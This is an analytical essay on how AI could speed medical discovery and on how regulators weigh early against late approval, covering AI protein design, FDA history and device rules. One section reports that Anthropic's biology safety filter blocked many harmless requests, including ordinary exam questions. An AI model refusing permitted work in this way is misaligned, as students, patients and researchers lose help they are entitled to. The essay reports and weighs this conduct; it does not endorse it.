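General models have since taken on some of this work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes small proteins that GPT-6.2 designed to bind to five target proteins, which is how many medicines act. A laboratory tested 322 designs and 35 of them (10.9%) bound, with at least one success for each target, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构* (2026). The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, reported a success rate of 19%. GPT-6.2 also relied on specialised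 models to work out the amino-acid sequences and pick which designs to test. It did better at rewriting parts of existing antibodies, where 66% of 272 redesigned fragments still bound.

In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Claude used specialised tools to run the whole design process. It chose where on each target the protein should attach, ran other people's protein-design software and selected the best results. Two outside companies made and tested the proteins. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound to their targets, with at least one success on 14 of the 15 targets. Anthropic puts the usual rate in the field at 10–15%. On one target, 40% of Claude's designs bound, compared with 3.7% of entries in an earlier design competition. On another, a smooth bacterial protein, all 90 designs failed.

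A protein that binds is still far from being a medicine. Anthropic points out that proteins of this kind are not a standard type of drug and that binding is only the first step. Its second experiment also shows that analysis may account for little of a delay. Claude turned a laboratory's raw measurements of a compound into finished results in 23 minutes, while the laboratory's own report had arrived four days after the first measurement. But a technician there had spent only about two minutes processing each such measurement. Most of the remaining time was spent waiting, which better analysis does not remove.

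### The disputed CRISPR-like system

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with finding a pattern of repeated DNA beside the enzyme's gene, under only high-level direction from scientists. The pattern is similar to CRISPR, the basis of modern gene editing, which scientists first noticed as repeated DNA in bacteria.

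The company asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of proteins for new systems of this type. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that 949 agent sessions ran for 21.5 hours without human input and filed 19 reports for people to review. One agent noticed the repeats while reading raw DNA, then checked them against known systems. Anthropic's scientists confirmed in the laboratory that the repeats produce short pieces of RNA. They had not shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knew what the system does.

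The dispute is over who made the CRISPR-like discovery first. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist from Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. Hunt's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that the team had also shared its unpublished work with Claude. Rodríguez Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but he suspected that people had steered the search more than Anthropic suggested.

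If the Copenhagen team had already made the finding, Claude's search brought it forward by less than Anthropic's account implies, though it would still be impressive for software to match years of specialists' work in a day. In either case, the effect on patients is not yet known. Regulators approved the first CRISPR medicine in 2023, 36 years after scientists first saw CRISPR's repeats and 11 years after they worked out how to use CRISPR to cut chosen DNA.

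### Amodei's compressed century

Supporters of faster AI can point to the 25 years when the CRISPR pattern in DNA was known but nobody saw its use. Amodei made this argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He forecast that once very powerful AI exists, biology and medicine could make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He thinks a small number of discoveries like CRISPR drive most progress, and that far more capable researchers could make them at ten times the present rate.

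Amodei accepts that experiments and trials take time, but argues that trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work. If a drug's effect is twice as large, a trial needs only about a quarter as many patients to detect it. Covid vaccines were authorised less than a year after the virus was sequenced, partly because their effect was large. But a drug to prevent dementia would lack two other advantages the vaccines had. Infections were so common that the trials produced results quickly, and governments had paid for factories before the results were in.

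The history of drug research is another reason to doubt that restricting general AI would delay new treatments. Jack Scannell and colleagues (2012) found that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research had halved roughly every nine years since 1950, even though chemists could make and test compounds far faster and DNA sequencing had become far cheaper. Scannell and Jim Bosley later argued that how well laboratory and animal tests predict results in people matters most. In their model, a small improvement in prediction helped more than testing ten times as many compounds.

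Both sides can use that finding. An AI that only produced more candidates would repeat the disappointment, but one that predicted which targets matter in people could raise the success rate, which would bring the largest gains. Better prediction is possible in principle, since Eric Minikel and colleagues (2024) found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed when human genetics linked the target to the disease. The main uncertainty in Amodei's forecast is whether AI can improve prediction in the same way for diseases where genetics is less helpful. Anthropic itself now writes that many obstacles to faster drug development are matters of policy and operations.

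### Whether specialised AI would be enough

Supporters of frontier restrictions also argue that medicine does not need the systems they want to stop. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI, makes this case in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. "Tool AI" lacks at least one of the three and stays under human control. AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein shapes very well but can do little else and does not act autonomously.

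Aguirre proposes a legal cap of 10²⁷ operations on the computation used to train any model. Training ESM3, one of the largest protein models of 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of the cap. Such models could therefore be trained with much more computation and still stay under it.

They are also still improving. In 2026 Biohub, a research organisation funded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, released open models trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. Biohub used them to design small proteins, and between 36% and 88% of these bound their targets, several of which are important in cancer. Those rates are higher than OpenAI's and most of Anthropic's, although the targets differed. A team led by Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR, has used AI to design a new DNA-cutting enzyme (Fierce Biotech, *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design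 arena*).

The best answer to Aguirre is that a specialised model does only one step, and somebody has to do the work between steps. Fortune (2026) reports that the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, two large American research organisations, are using Claude agents for this work. In the protein experiment, specialised models produced the designs, but Claude ran the models, which would have taken experts days or weeks.

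Specialised models may also depend on general ones. OpenAI built GPT-4b micro, a model for redesigning proteins, from a scaled-down version of its general model GPT-4o. Ars Technica's *OpenAI starts offering a biology-tuned LLM* (2026) describes a later biology model, GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI trained on common tasks in the field. If general models stopped improving, specialised models built from them would probably improve more slowly.

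But scientists would keep their current general models during a pause, so medicine would lose the improvement that the next ones would bring. Anthropic's experiment gives a rough idea of the size of that improvement. Two Claude models designed proteins for the same set of targets, and 22.6% of designs from the weaker model, Opus 4.8, bound, compared with 26.7% from the stronger Mythos Preview. To get ten proteins that bind, a laboratory would have to test about 44 designs from Opus 4.8 or 37 from Mythos Preview. The weaker model also succeeded on a target important in arthritis where the stronger one failed.

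The difference would grow with a longer pause. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports a rate of nearly 50% for the later Mythos 5.1, on 12 targets. A laboratory limited to Opus 4.8 might therefore need more than twice as many designs. Since laboratories test designs in batches, the extra designs would add more to the cost than to the time. The loss would be much larger if a future model could predict how a drug will behave in people, which no specialised or general model can do reliably now.

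### Safeguards that block biologists

Researchers can also lose access to a model that already exists, as they did when Anthropic blocked Fable 5 from answering most questions about biology. The company used a filter, a smaller AI system that checks each request and sends those it flags as risky to the less capable Opus 5. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers, partly because Anthropic was promoting the model for drug discovery.

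At first the filter blocked many harmless requests. In a small informal test, it blocked 43 of 120 ordinary multiple-choice exam questions, including all 15 on high-school biology, while an older Claude model answered every one. After Anthropic retrained the filter in August, it sent biology requests to the weaker model about 85% less often, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). This mostly helped students, patients and doctors. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional drug development.

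Restrictions on these subjects are hard to loosen because the same knowledge can help people make both medicines and weapons. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the germ they want to protect people against. A would-be attacker can describe a weapons project as this kind of medical work.

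Some evidence suggests that the danger is real. SecureBio, which tests AI for biological risks, found that an early version of GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert on its tests of relevant knowledge. Suspected state-backed groups have also tried to use Claude for bioweapons research, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic says it blocked state-sponsored attempts to use Claude for bioweapons research* (2026). Making a weapon also takes equipment and practical skill, so neither finding shows how much the filter lowers the risk.

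The delay to new treatments is also uncertain, but the earlier formula gives a sense of its size. If a researcher waits six months for access to the blocked model, the drug arrives about two weeks late if that model would make discovery 10% faster than the fallback, and three months late if it would make discovery twice as fast. Anthropic also argues that the alternative to the broad filter was to hold back Fable 5 until a more precise filter was ready, which would have delayed everyone else's access by weeks or months.

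Trusted-access schemes try to reduce the burden of restrictions on researchers by checking the person instead of the question. An earlier Anthropic safeguards plan let some users bypass its filters after staff had examined their organisation and its information security. Anthropic and the US government have since set up a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved scientists a version of Anthropic's strongest model with looser limits on biology. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1, the program had its first participants but was open only to American organisations. OpenAI also first offered GPT-Rosalind only to corporate customers in the United States, according to heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*.

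Vetting cannot exclude every dangerous person. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. Vetting can also exclude people with good reasons to want access. Nipah virus, one of the targets in Anthropic's protein experiments, causes deadly outbreaks in Bangladesh in most years, but a laboratory in Dhaka could not have joined the programme on the terms Anthropic announced with Fable 5.1.

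## Approving too early and approving too late

After scientists find a treatment that seems to work, a regulator has to decide whether companies may sell it, and it can make two kinds of mistake. A false approval (which statisticians call a Type I error) allows a product that is useless or harmful. A false delay (a Type II error) refuses or holds up a product that would have helped. Requiring more evidence makes false approvals rarer, but it also means good products reach patients later.

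People have argued about the balance between approving too early and approving too late since the drug laws of the 1960s, and both sides of the dispute over medical AI borrow from that argument. RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026) warns that the benefits of clinical AI may reach patients abroad before they reach Americans. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that devices are approved too early, because randomised trials supported fewer than 2% of the AI devices the FDA had cleared.

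### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe deformities in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. American law at the time required companies to show that a drug was safe but not that it worked, and a drug could go on sale if the FDA did not object within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, kept thalidomide off the American market because she thought the company had not tested it properly.

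Thalidomide reached American patients anyway, because the law hardly controlled experimental use. David Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), writes that 1,200 doctors received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets and gave them to about 20,000 people. Ten women who took these tablets early in pregnancy had babies with deformities.

In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval. Companies now needed the FDA's permission to test a drug on people, and had to prove in controlled studies that it worked. The drug maker Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages for a new drug in 1958 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic ten years later.

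American companies introduced 233 new drugs between 1957 and 1961, but only 93 in the next five years and 76 in the five after that.

### Peltzman's estimate and the drug lag

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to work out whether the 1962 drug law was worth having. He used earlier data to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without it, and attributed the whole shortfall to the law. According to Seidman's summary, Peltzman found that consumers saved about $100 million a year by not buying drugs that did not work, but lost $300–400 million from having fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million from weaker competition. Peltzman was more tentative about safety, but thought people would probably be better off accepting a higher risk of another thalidomide in return for faster access to major advances.

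The weakest step in Peltzman's argument is blaming the law for the whole shortfall. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), list other possible causes. For example, chemists may already have made the easier discoveries, and thalidomide may have made doctors and companies more cautious whatever the law required. To separate the law's effect from these causes, they compared the United States with Britain, which did not tighten its rules as much in the 1960s. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the American figure would have fallen as much as the British one anyway, the law roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. Their more careful estimates are that it multiplied the cost by 1.8 to 2.3. The law therefore did slow innovation, but by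 much less than Peltzman thought.

The FDA replied that the number of important new drugs had stayed steady. But as Grabowski and colleagues point out, experts do not agree on which drugs are important, and most academic lists also show a decline. An FDA official told a Senate hearing that the agency had no way to price a human life or a baby's missing limbs. That is a fair objection to Peltzman's method, but the FDA did not compare the deaths and injuries on each side either, which it could have done without using money.

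The pharmacologist William Wardell compared drugs in Britain and the United States and found that Britain had got many useful ones first between 1962 and 1971, a gap that became known as the "drug lag". In his best-known example, Americans waited five years longer than the British for nitrazepam, a relatively safe sleeping pill. According to Econlib, he estimated that more than 3,700 Americans may have died because they took more dangerous drugs instead.

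Gaylord Nelson, who chaired the Senate hearings, kept challenging Peltzman to name one important drug that Americans lacked. Peltzman's examples included practolol, a British heart drug that some patients with asthma could take when they could not tolerate the American alternative. Practolol later turned out to damage some patients' eyes and scar the lining of the abdomen, so the drug lag had protected Americans from it. The maker withdrew the drug from general use in 1975.

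Wardell had looked at many drugs, so one bad example does not refute him. FDA managers came to agree with him about heart drugs. The agency approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, and Seidman reports that staff blamed one official who distrusted drug companies and could block approvals. By 1974 Wardell thought the FDA had improved markedly.

### The invisible graveyard

Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, has long applied the phrase "invisible graveyard" to the FDA. In FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), he argues that the agency has an incentive to delay because journalists can find the people killed by a bad drug and ask who approved it, but cannot find the victims of a delay.

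Officials have described the same pressure. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, said that Congress had held more hearings criticising approvals than he could count, but that he could find none about a failure to approve a drug. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* quotes Henry Miller, who led the agency's review of genetically engineered insulin in the early 1980s. His team was ready to recommend approval after four months, but his supervisor refused to sign because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. The FDA approved the insulin about a month later, so the story is stronger evidence that the pressure exists than that it causes harm.

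Patients can make the deaths from delay visible. People with AIDS campaigned so effectively in the 1980s that the FDA began to release some drugs sooner. A speaker quoted in *Unhealthy Pharmaceutical Regulation* says the agency had been "protecting people to death". During the Covid pandemic, Tabarrok kept a public count of Americans who had died since Pfizer asked the FDA to authorise its vaccine. Marginal Revolution's *The Invisible Graveyard is Invisible No More* (2021) repeats one of his totals, 14,696. Immediate authorisation would not have saved all of them, because Pfizer had few doses at first and the vaccine took weeks to work.

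Tabarrok also argues that mistaken approvals get corrected, because doctors notice when a drug on sale harms people, while a drug that the FDA rejects is almost never reconsidered. But correction can take years. Merck began selling Vioxx, a painkiller for arthritis, in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004 after it was found to cause heart attacks.

Vioxx can also change the conclusion about whether faster approval saves lives. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees in return for deadlines on its decisions, and the average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* that the faster reviews saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life and caused the loss of at most 56,000.

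However, they counted only about 1,350 deaths from Vioxx, based on voluntary reports to the FDA. David Graham and colleagues (2005) studied the records of a large Californian health plan and estimated that Vioxx had caused at least 88,000 cases of serious heart disease nationwide. If 44% of these were fatal, as is typical of heart attacks, and each person who died lost 16 years of life, Vioxx alone took away more than 600,000 years of life, about twice the highest estimate of the benefit. But the FDA might also have approved Vioxx after a slower review, so the deadlines did not necessarily cause these deaths.

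A Harvard study described in MM+M, a trade magazine, provides more direct evidence against the deadlines. Of 97 drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline, 14% later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of 216 others. Those percentages represent only about 14 drugs and six drugs, respectively. Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reports that the FDA was preparing a rebuttal.

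Some critics would let companies sell drugs without the FDA's permission. In an exchange reproduced in *Surgery Works Well Without the FDA*, the blogger Alex Telford objects that about 90% of drugs that enter trials are less safe or effective than existing ones, so releasing everything would probably do more harm than good. The reply is that companies do not want to sell products worse than their competitors'. This is not very reassuring about drugs because, as Seidman explains, the doctor who chooses a drug doesn't take it and relies heavily on what the manufacturer says about it.

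### How much risk of a false approval to accept

Drug trials are usually designed so that a useless drug has at most a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, whatever the disease. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) and a later version of the paper (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) instead use Bayesian decision analysis, which assigns a level of harm to each kind of mistake and selects the trial design that does patients the least harm on average.

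In the model, a drug either works or is useless with side effects, and the two are equally likely before the trial. Approving a useless drug causes each patient a loss of c₁, the harm from side effects, while rejecting a drug that works causes a loss of c₂, the severity of the disease. Both are on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). The researchers estimated c₂ from American data on death and disability and set c₁ at 0.07 for every drug, based on the average harm from medical treatment. They also counted harm during the trial, when some patients take a useless drug or everyone waits for a good one.

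If p is the chance that the drug works, given the trial results, approval does less harm than rejection when

p × c₂ > (1 − p) × c₁, which means p > c₁ / (c₁ + c₂).

For pancreatic cancer, with a severity of 0.71, the regulator should approve a drug that has more than a 9% chance of working (0.07 ÷ 0.78). For prostate cancer, with a severity of 0.05, the chance must be above 58%. The table shows how often a useless drug would pass the best trial for each disease.

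| Disease | Severity | Approve if the chance that the drug works is above | Chance that a useless drug passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 9% | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 13% | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 28% | 5% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 58% | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 58% | 1.2% |

Isakov and colleagues estimate that the optimal limit on a drug trial's false-positive rate is 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By that measure, the usual 2.5% is much too strict for the deadliest diseases and slightly too lax for some others.

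A false approval rate of 27.9% means that 27.9% of useless drugs would be approved. Half the drugs in the model work and nearly all of those pass, so about 22% of approved drugs would be useless. If only one drug in ten worked, about 72% of the drugs approved after the same trial would be useless. The regulator should then be stricter, and the best false approval rate for a trial of the same size would fall to about 8%.

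The model also assumes that an effective drug removes the whole burden of the disease, but many cancer drugs add only months of life. If a drug removed a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the severity at stake for each patient would be about 0.07. Pneumonia caused by respiratory syncytial virus has the same severity, and the model allows a false approval rate of only 4.5% for drugs that treat it.

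Tabarrok thinks the model is too cautious. It assumes a fixed supply of drugs to test, but expensive trials discourage companies from developing new ones. It also doesn't allow for a false approval being reversed later.

The FDA has since drafted guidance on Bayesian methods in drug trials. But the first approach in the draft still bases trial design on the usual rate of false approvals, according to Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science's *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026).

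### An example with medical AI

Suppose a new diagnostic tool has a 70% chance of saving 50 lives a year and a 30% chance of causing 80 deaths a year by missing illnesses that doctors would have caught. The regulator can approve it immediately or require a one-year trial, and considers the effects over the next five years.

| Policy | If the tool is good | If it is harmful | Expected lives saved |
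|---|---|---|---|
| Release with no monitoring | 250 saved | 400 lost | 0.7 × 250 − 0.3 × 400 = 55 |
| One-year trial, then release if good | 200 saved | none lost | 0.7 × 200 = 140 |
| Release, with monitoring that is certain to catch harm after a year | 250 saved | 80 lost | 0.7 × 250 − 0.3 × 80 = 151 |

Release with perfect monitoring does better than the trial because patients get the tool in the first year, when it saves 11 lives on average (0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 80). But monitoring might miss the harm. If it catches a harmful tool after a year with probability d, and otherwise never does, the expected number of lives saved is

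0.7 × 250 − 0.3 × [80d + 400(1 − d)] = 55 + 96d.

This is more than 140 only if d is above 85/96, or about 89%. Even if monitoring is certain to catch the harm, the trial is better if catching it takes longer than about 17 months.

These figures favor the trial by assuming it never makes a mistake. If it rejected one good tool in ten and approved one harmful tool in 20, it would save about 121 lives, and monitoring would need to catch harm only 69% of the time to match it. The figures also leave out the patients in the trial. If a randomly chosen half of the hospitals used the tool during the trial year, the expected total would rise from 140 to 145.5.

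Monitoring can also lead to mistakes. If it led to one in ten good tools being wrongly withdrawn after a year, the 151 would fall to 137, which is worse than the trial.

Catching 89% of harmful tools within a year would be difficult. Suppose doctors use the tool on 100,000 patients a year, 4% of whom would die anyway. A harmful tool would raise the number of deaths from about 4,000 to 4,080, but chance alone often moves that total by 60 or more. A trial that counted only deaths would have the same problem. In both cases, harm would be easier to detect by counting outcomes the tool affects more directly, such as missed strokes.

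### What to compare the tool with

The 80 deaths in the example are in addition to those that already occur under doctors' care. Where there is no doctor, a tool that misses an illness often leaves the patient no worse off, though it may falsely reassure someone who would otherwise have travelled to a hospital. Suppose the harmful version would cause 10 extra deaths a year there instead of 80, and the good version would still save 50 lives a year. Releasing the tool immediately, without monitoring, would then save 160 lives over five years (0.7 × 250 − 0.3 × 50), compared with 140 if a trial were held first.

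The argument for a weaker standard where doctors are scarce is that requiring software to match a good doctor protects people who have one, but may leave everyone else without care.

Critics answer that this creates a double standard, in which rich patients get proven care and poor patients get whatever is better than nothing. The lack of a doctor is partly a political choice. A government that can point to a cheap chatbot may put off hiring nurses, and the chatbot should then be compared with those nurses rather than with no care. The tool may also work less well in a poor district if its makers built it with data from rich hospitals, and there may be nobody nearby to correct its mistakes or treat the conditions it finds.

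Medical researchers had a similar dispute in the 1990s. They knew that a long course of the drug AZT cut the transmission of HIV from mothers to babies by about two-thirds, but few women in poor countries could get it. Researchers there tested a shorter, cheaper course against a placebo. Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe called such trials unethical in 1997, because no one would have allowed them in the United States. Defenders replied that the women's real alternative was no treatment. In a trial in Thailand, the short course halved transmission.

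Some of the disagreement goes away if a regulator sets separate standards for a tool's performance and for the evidence behind it. The regulator can reasonably allow a tool that is worse than a specialist for people who will never see a specialist, while still requiring solid evidence that the tool is better than what they have now. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult enrolled more than 9,000 patients, so good evidence can be gathered even where doctors are scarce. Separate standards do not address the worry that governments will stop hiring.

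While people wait for a product to be approved, they may use something else that is also untested. Mulligan (2021) argues in *Peltzman Revisited* that studies of drug regulation are incomplete if they ignore these substitutes, because much of what people use is outside the FDA's control and may be unsafe or ineffective. For example, if a regulator holds back a purpose-built medical chatbot for a year of tests, many patients will spend that year asking a general chatbot that nobody has approved for medical use.

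### Where software differs from drugs

A drug stays the same after approval, but a company can change its software every week. Being able to fix faults within days makes early release less risky, but each change can introduce a new fault, and evidence about one version may not apply to the next. GPT-4o, the model used in the Kenyan trial, was already old when the results came out. A year-long trial can therefore delay a tool and still leave the regulator unsure about the version patients will use.

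Withdrawing software is also easier than withdrawing a drug. If a tool runs on the company's own servers, the company can switch it off everywhere within minutes, while a drug recall has to reach pharmacies and patients' homes. This saves little time if nobody knows there is a problem. Vioxx stayed on sale for five years because it took that long to establish the danger. Switching off a tool can also do harm if a hospital has cut staff because of it or if the hospital's doctors are out of practice at working without it.

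Harmful drugs and faulty software can both injure many patients in the same way. Doctors usually take up a new drug gradually, but a software update can reach every user on the same day. If an update makes a chatbot give dangerous advice in one of every 10,000 medical conversations, and people have a million of these conversations a day, about 100 will include dangerous advice on the first day. A second opinion may not help if it comes from another product built on the same foundation model. Staged authorisation, which starts with a limited group of patients, reduces this danger only if later updates also go to a small group first.

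## How the US Food and Drug Administration weighs benefit and risk

American law requires "reasonable assurance" that a medical device is safe and effective, but it sets no fixed limit on how often a device may fail. The FDA must weigh the probable benefit to health against the probable risk of injury or illness, a judgment called a benefit-risk determination. How thorough this determination is depends on what the product is for and how it reaches the market, and some medical software never receives one.

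### Routes to market

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Staff at a family doctor's practice take the photographs, and the program either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in a year. It was the first device the FDA allowed to give a screening result without a clinician also interpreting the images.

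A product that is not a drug is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The maker's claims therefore matter as much as the technology. IDx-DR was clearly a device, because its maker sold it to detect a disease. In 2024 Dexcom added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors to turn users' readings into wellness advice. The company said this needed no premarket submission, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive.

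The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I is for low-risk products, such as bandages, and most need no review before sale. Class II is for moderate-risk devices, and class III is for high-risk ones, such as pacemakers. A new kind of device starts in class III even if it is harmless, because there is no existing device to compare it with, but its maker can ask for a lower class through a route called De Novo.

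| Route | When a maker uses it | What the maker has to show | FDA's target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already lawfully on sale | The new device has the same intended use and is as safe and effective as the old one | 90 days |
| De Novo | No similar device exists, and the risk is low to moderate | The probable benefits outweigh the probable risks, given the rules the FDA will set for this type of device | 150 days |
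| Premarket approval | The risk is high | Scientific evidence, usually including clinical trials, that this particular device is safe and effective | 180 days, or 320 if an outside panel advises |

(The targets leave out the time the FDA spends waiting for the company to answer questions.)

The FDA reviewed IDx-DR through the De Novo route and put it in class II. EyeArt, a rival program, needed only a 510(k) clearance in 2020 because the FDA could compare it with IDx-DR, though EyeArt's maker still tested it on patients.

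More than 96% of AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, according to figures from the American Hospital Association in the trade magazine 24x7, so for nearly all medical AI the FDA mainly asks whether a product is as good as an older one. This saves time if the older product was well tested, but otherwise a weak standard of evidence can pass from one product to the next. The hospital association, by contrast, says the 510(k) process limits how many uses a maker can apply for at once, which may slow adoption and raise costs.

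### The benefit-risk factors

Guidance from the FDA (2019) lists the factors reviewers should consider for De Novo requests and premarket approvals. The table applies those factors to IDx-DR, using the trial that supported its authorisation. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and produced usable results for 819. The program flagged 173 of the 198 who had more than mild eye disease (87.4%) and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not (89.5%).

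| Factor | IDx-DR |
|---|---|
| Type and size of the benefit | Earlier treatment, which can prevent loss of sight |
| Chance that a patient benefits | Small, because most people screened do not have the disease |
| How long the benefit lasts | Possibly for life |
| Type, severity and likelihood of harm | Photography is safe, so the harm comes from wrong results |
| How long the harm lasts | Often until the next yearly test, but lost sight may not return |
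| False results | 25 of 198 sick people missed, 65 of 621 others wrongly referred |
| Uncertainty | One trial, which measured accuracy and not sight |
| The disease | Common among people with diabetes, with few early symptoms |
| Patients' views of the risk | Many might accept an unneeded eye examination to avoid going blind |
| Alternatives | An eye specialist, whom about half of Americans with diabetes do not see each year |
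| Ways to reduce the risk | Train staff, specify the camera and exclude people already diagnosed |
| Evidence after sale | Can answer remaining questions about performance in ordinary clinics |
| Unmet need | Large, because so many people go unscreened |

The case for IDx-DR depends on how many people would otherwise see a specialist. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people with diabetes have the eye disease that IDx-DR detects, that half of the 1,000 see a specialist each year, and that specialists miss nothing. Without the program, 50 people get a diagnosis. If the program screens everyone instead, it finds about 87 and sends about 94 people without the eye disease for an examination. But if all 1,000 would have seen a specialist anyway, the program misses about 13 people the specialist would have found.

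The guidance gives the factors no weights, so two reviewers can agree on every factor and still reach different conclusions. It also has no separate entry for deaths during a delay, but these can still influence a decision because a patient with no good alternative loses more by waiting. Lenz (2026) writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that, under the guidance, the FDA may also authorise a device while questions about its effectiveness remain, if postmarket data can answer them. Lenz, a device specialist who writes for a blog on FDA law, adds that the agency has been reluctant to do this in practice.

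### Approving changes in advance

Device makers usually need a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI, which improves when its makers retrain it on new data. The FDA therefore lets a maker submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan describes the planned changes, how the maker will test each one, what result counts as a pass, and the changes' possible benefits and risks.

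The maker of a retinal program might plan to retrain it on photographs from a new camera. The plan could require the new version to find at least 87% of diseased eyes in a fresh set of images, with no large drop for any group of patients. The maker can release the new version without another review if it passes, but has to keep the old version if it fails. A change that gives the program a new purpose, such as detecting glaucoma, would normally need its own application.

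Suppose such a program screens a million people a year, 50,000 of whom have the disease. An update that raises the share it finds from 87% to 90% would find 1,500 more people a year, so a five-month review would leave 625 of them undiagnosed for longer. But a faulty update might pass the maker's tests and lower the share to 80%. The program would then miss 3,500 more people in a year. If a review would have stopped the faulty update, and nobody would otherwise notice the fault for a year, the plan finds more disease overall only if

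625 × (1 − q) > 3,500 × q, which means q < 15%,

where q is the share of updates that pass the maker's tests but are faulty. The value of a plan therefore depends on how good its tests are.

### Decision support without review

The 21st Century Cures Act leaves clinical decision support out of the definition of a device only if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as an ECG tracing.
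2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that the professional is not meant to rely mainly on the software.

IDx-DR fails the first criterion, and a chatbot for patients fails the third. AI Consult, the assistant in the Kenyan clinics, might meet all four if a company sold it in the United States and it explained its warnings well enough.

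In 2022 the FDA interpreted the third criterion narrowly. Software that gave one specific answer instead of a list of options counted as a device, partly because of automation bias. In January 2026 the agency relaxed this through a policy called enforcement discretion. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option makes clinical sense and the software meets the other criteria. This covers, for example, a program that reads a radiologist's written findings and proposes a single diagnosis for the radiologist to check. Because the policy is a choice about enforcement, the FDA could reverse it without a new law.

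The 2026 guidance addresses automation bias mainly through the fourth criterion. It recommends that makers explain in plain language what data the software uses, how it reaches its recommendations and where it is unreliable. Software for urgent decisions still needs review, because a clinician has little time to check the reasoning and is more likely to accept the software's recommendation. An alert to treat sepsis within the hour would still count as a device.

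Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner at the time, argued that companies whose software only provides information should not need the agency's permission. Supporters added that doctors already consult textbooks and search engines that no regulator has checked. They also thought the old policy was perverse because it let a company avoid review by adding worse options to a correct answer.

Critics reply that software can meet the fourth criterion if clinicians are able to check its advice, even if they don't check it. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even very experienced radiologists did much worse when shown wrong suggestions. Software that reads mammograms still needs FDA review, but written advice may sway doctors just as easily. Checking is also harder with a large language model, which can produce a convincing explanation that does not reflect how it reached its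 answer.

Unlike device makers, makers of exempt software do not have to report injuries to the FDA, so the agency gives up much of its postmarket information along with the premarket review. This makes faster release harder to defend, because the FDA has less information about failures.

### The 2026 paper on generative AI

Generative AI is harder to test than a program like IDx-DR because nobody can list everything a patient might type. The same product may also perform several tasks and answer the same question differently at different times. As MedTech Dive points out, this makes it hard to determine the limits of its intended use.

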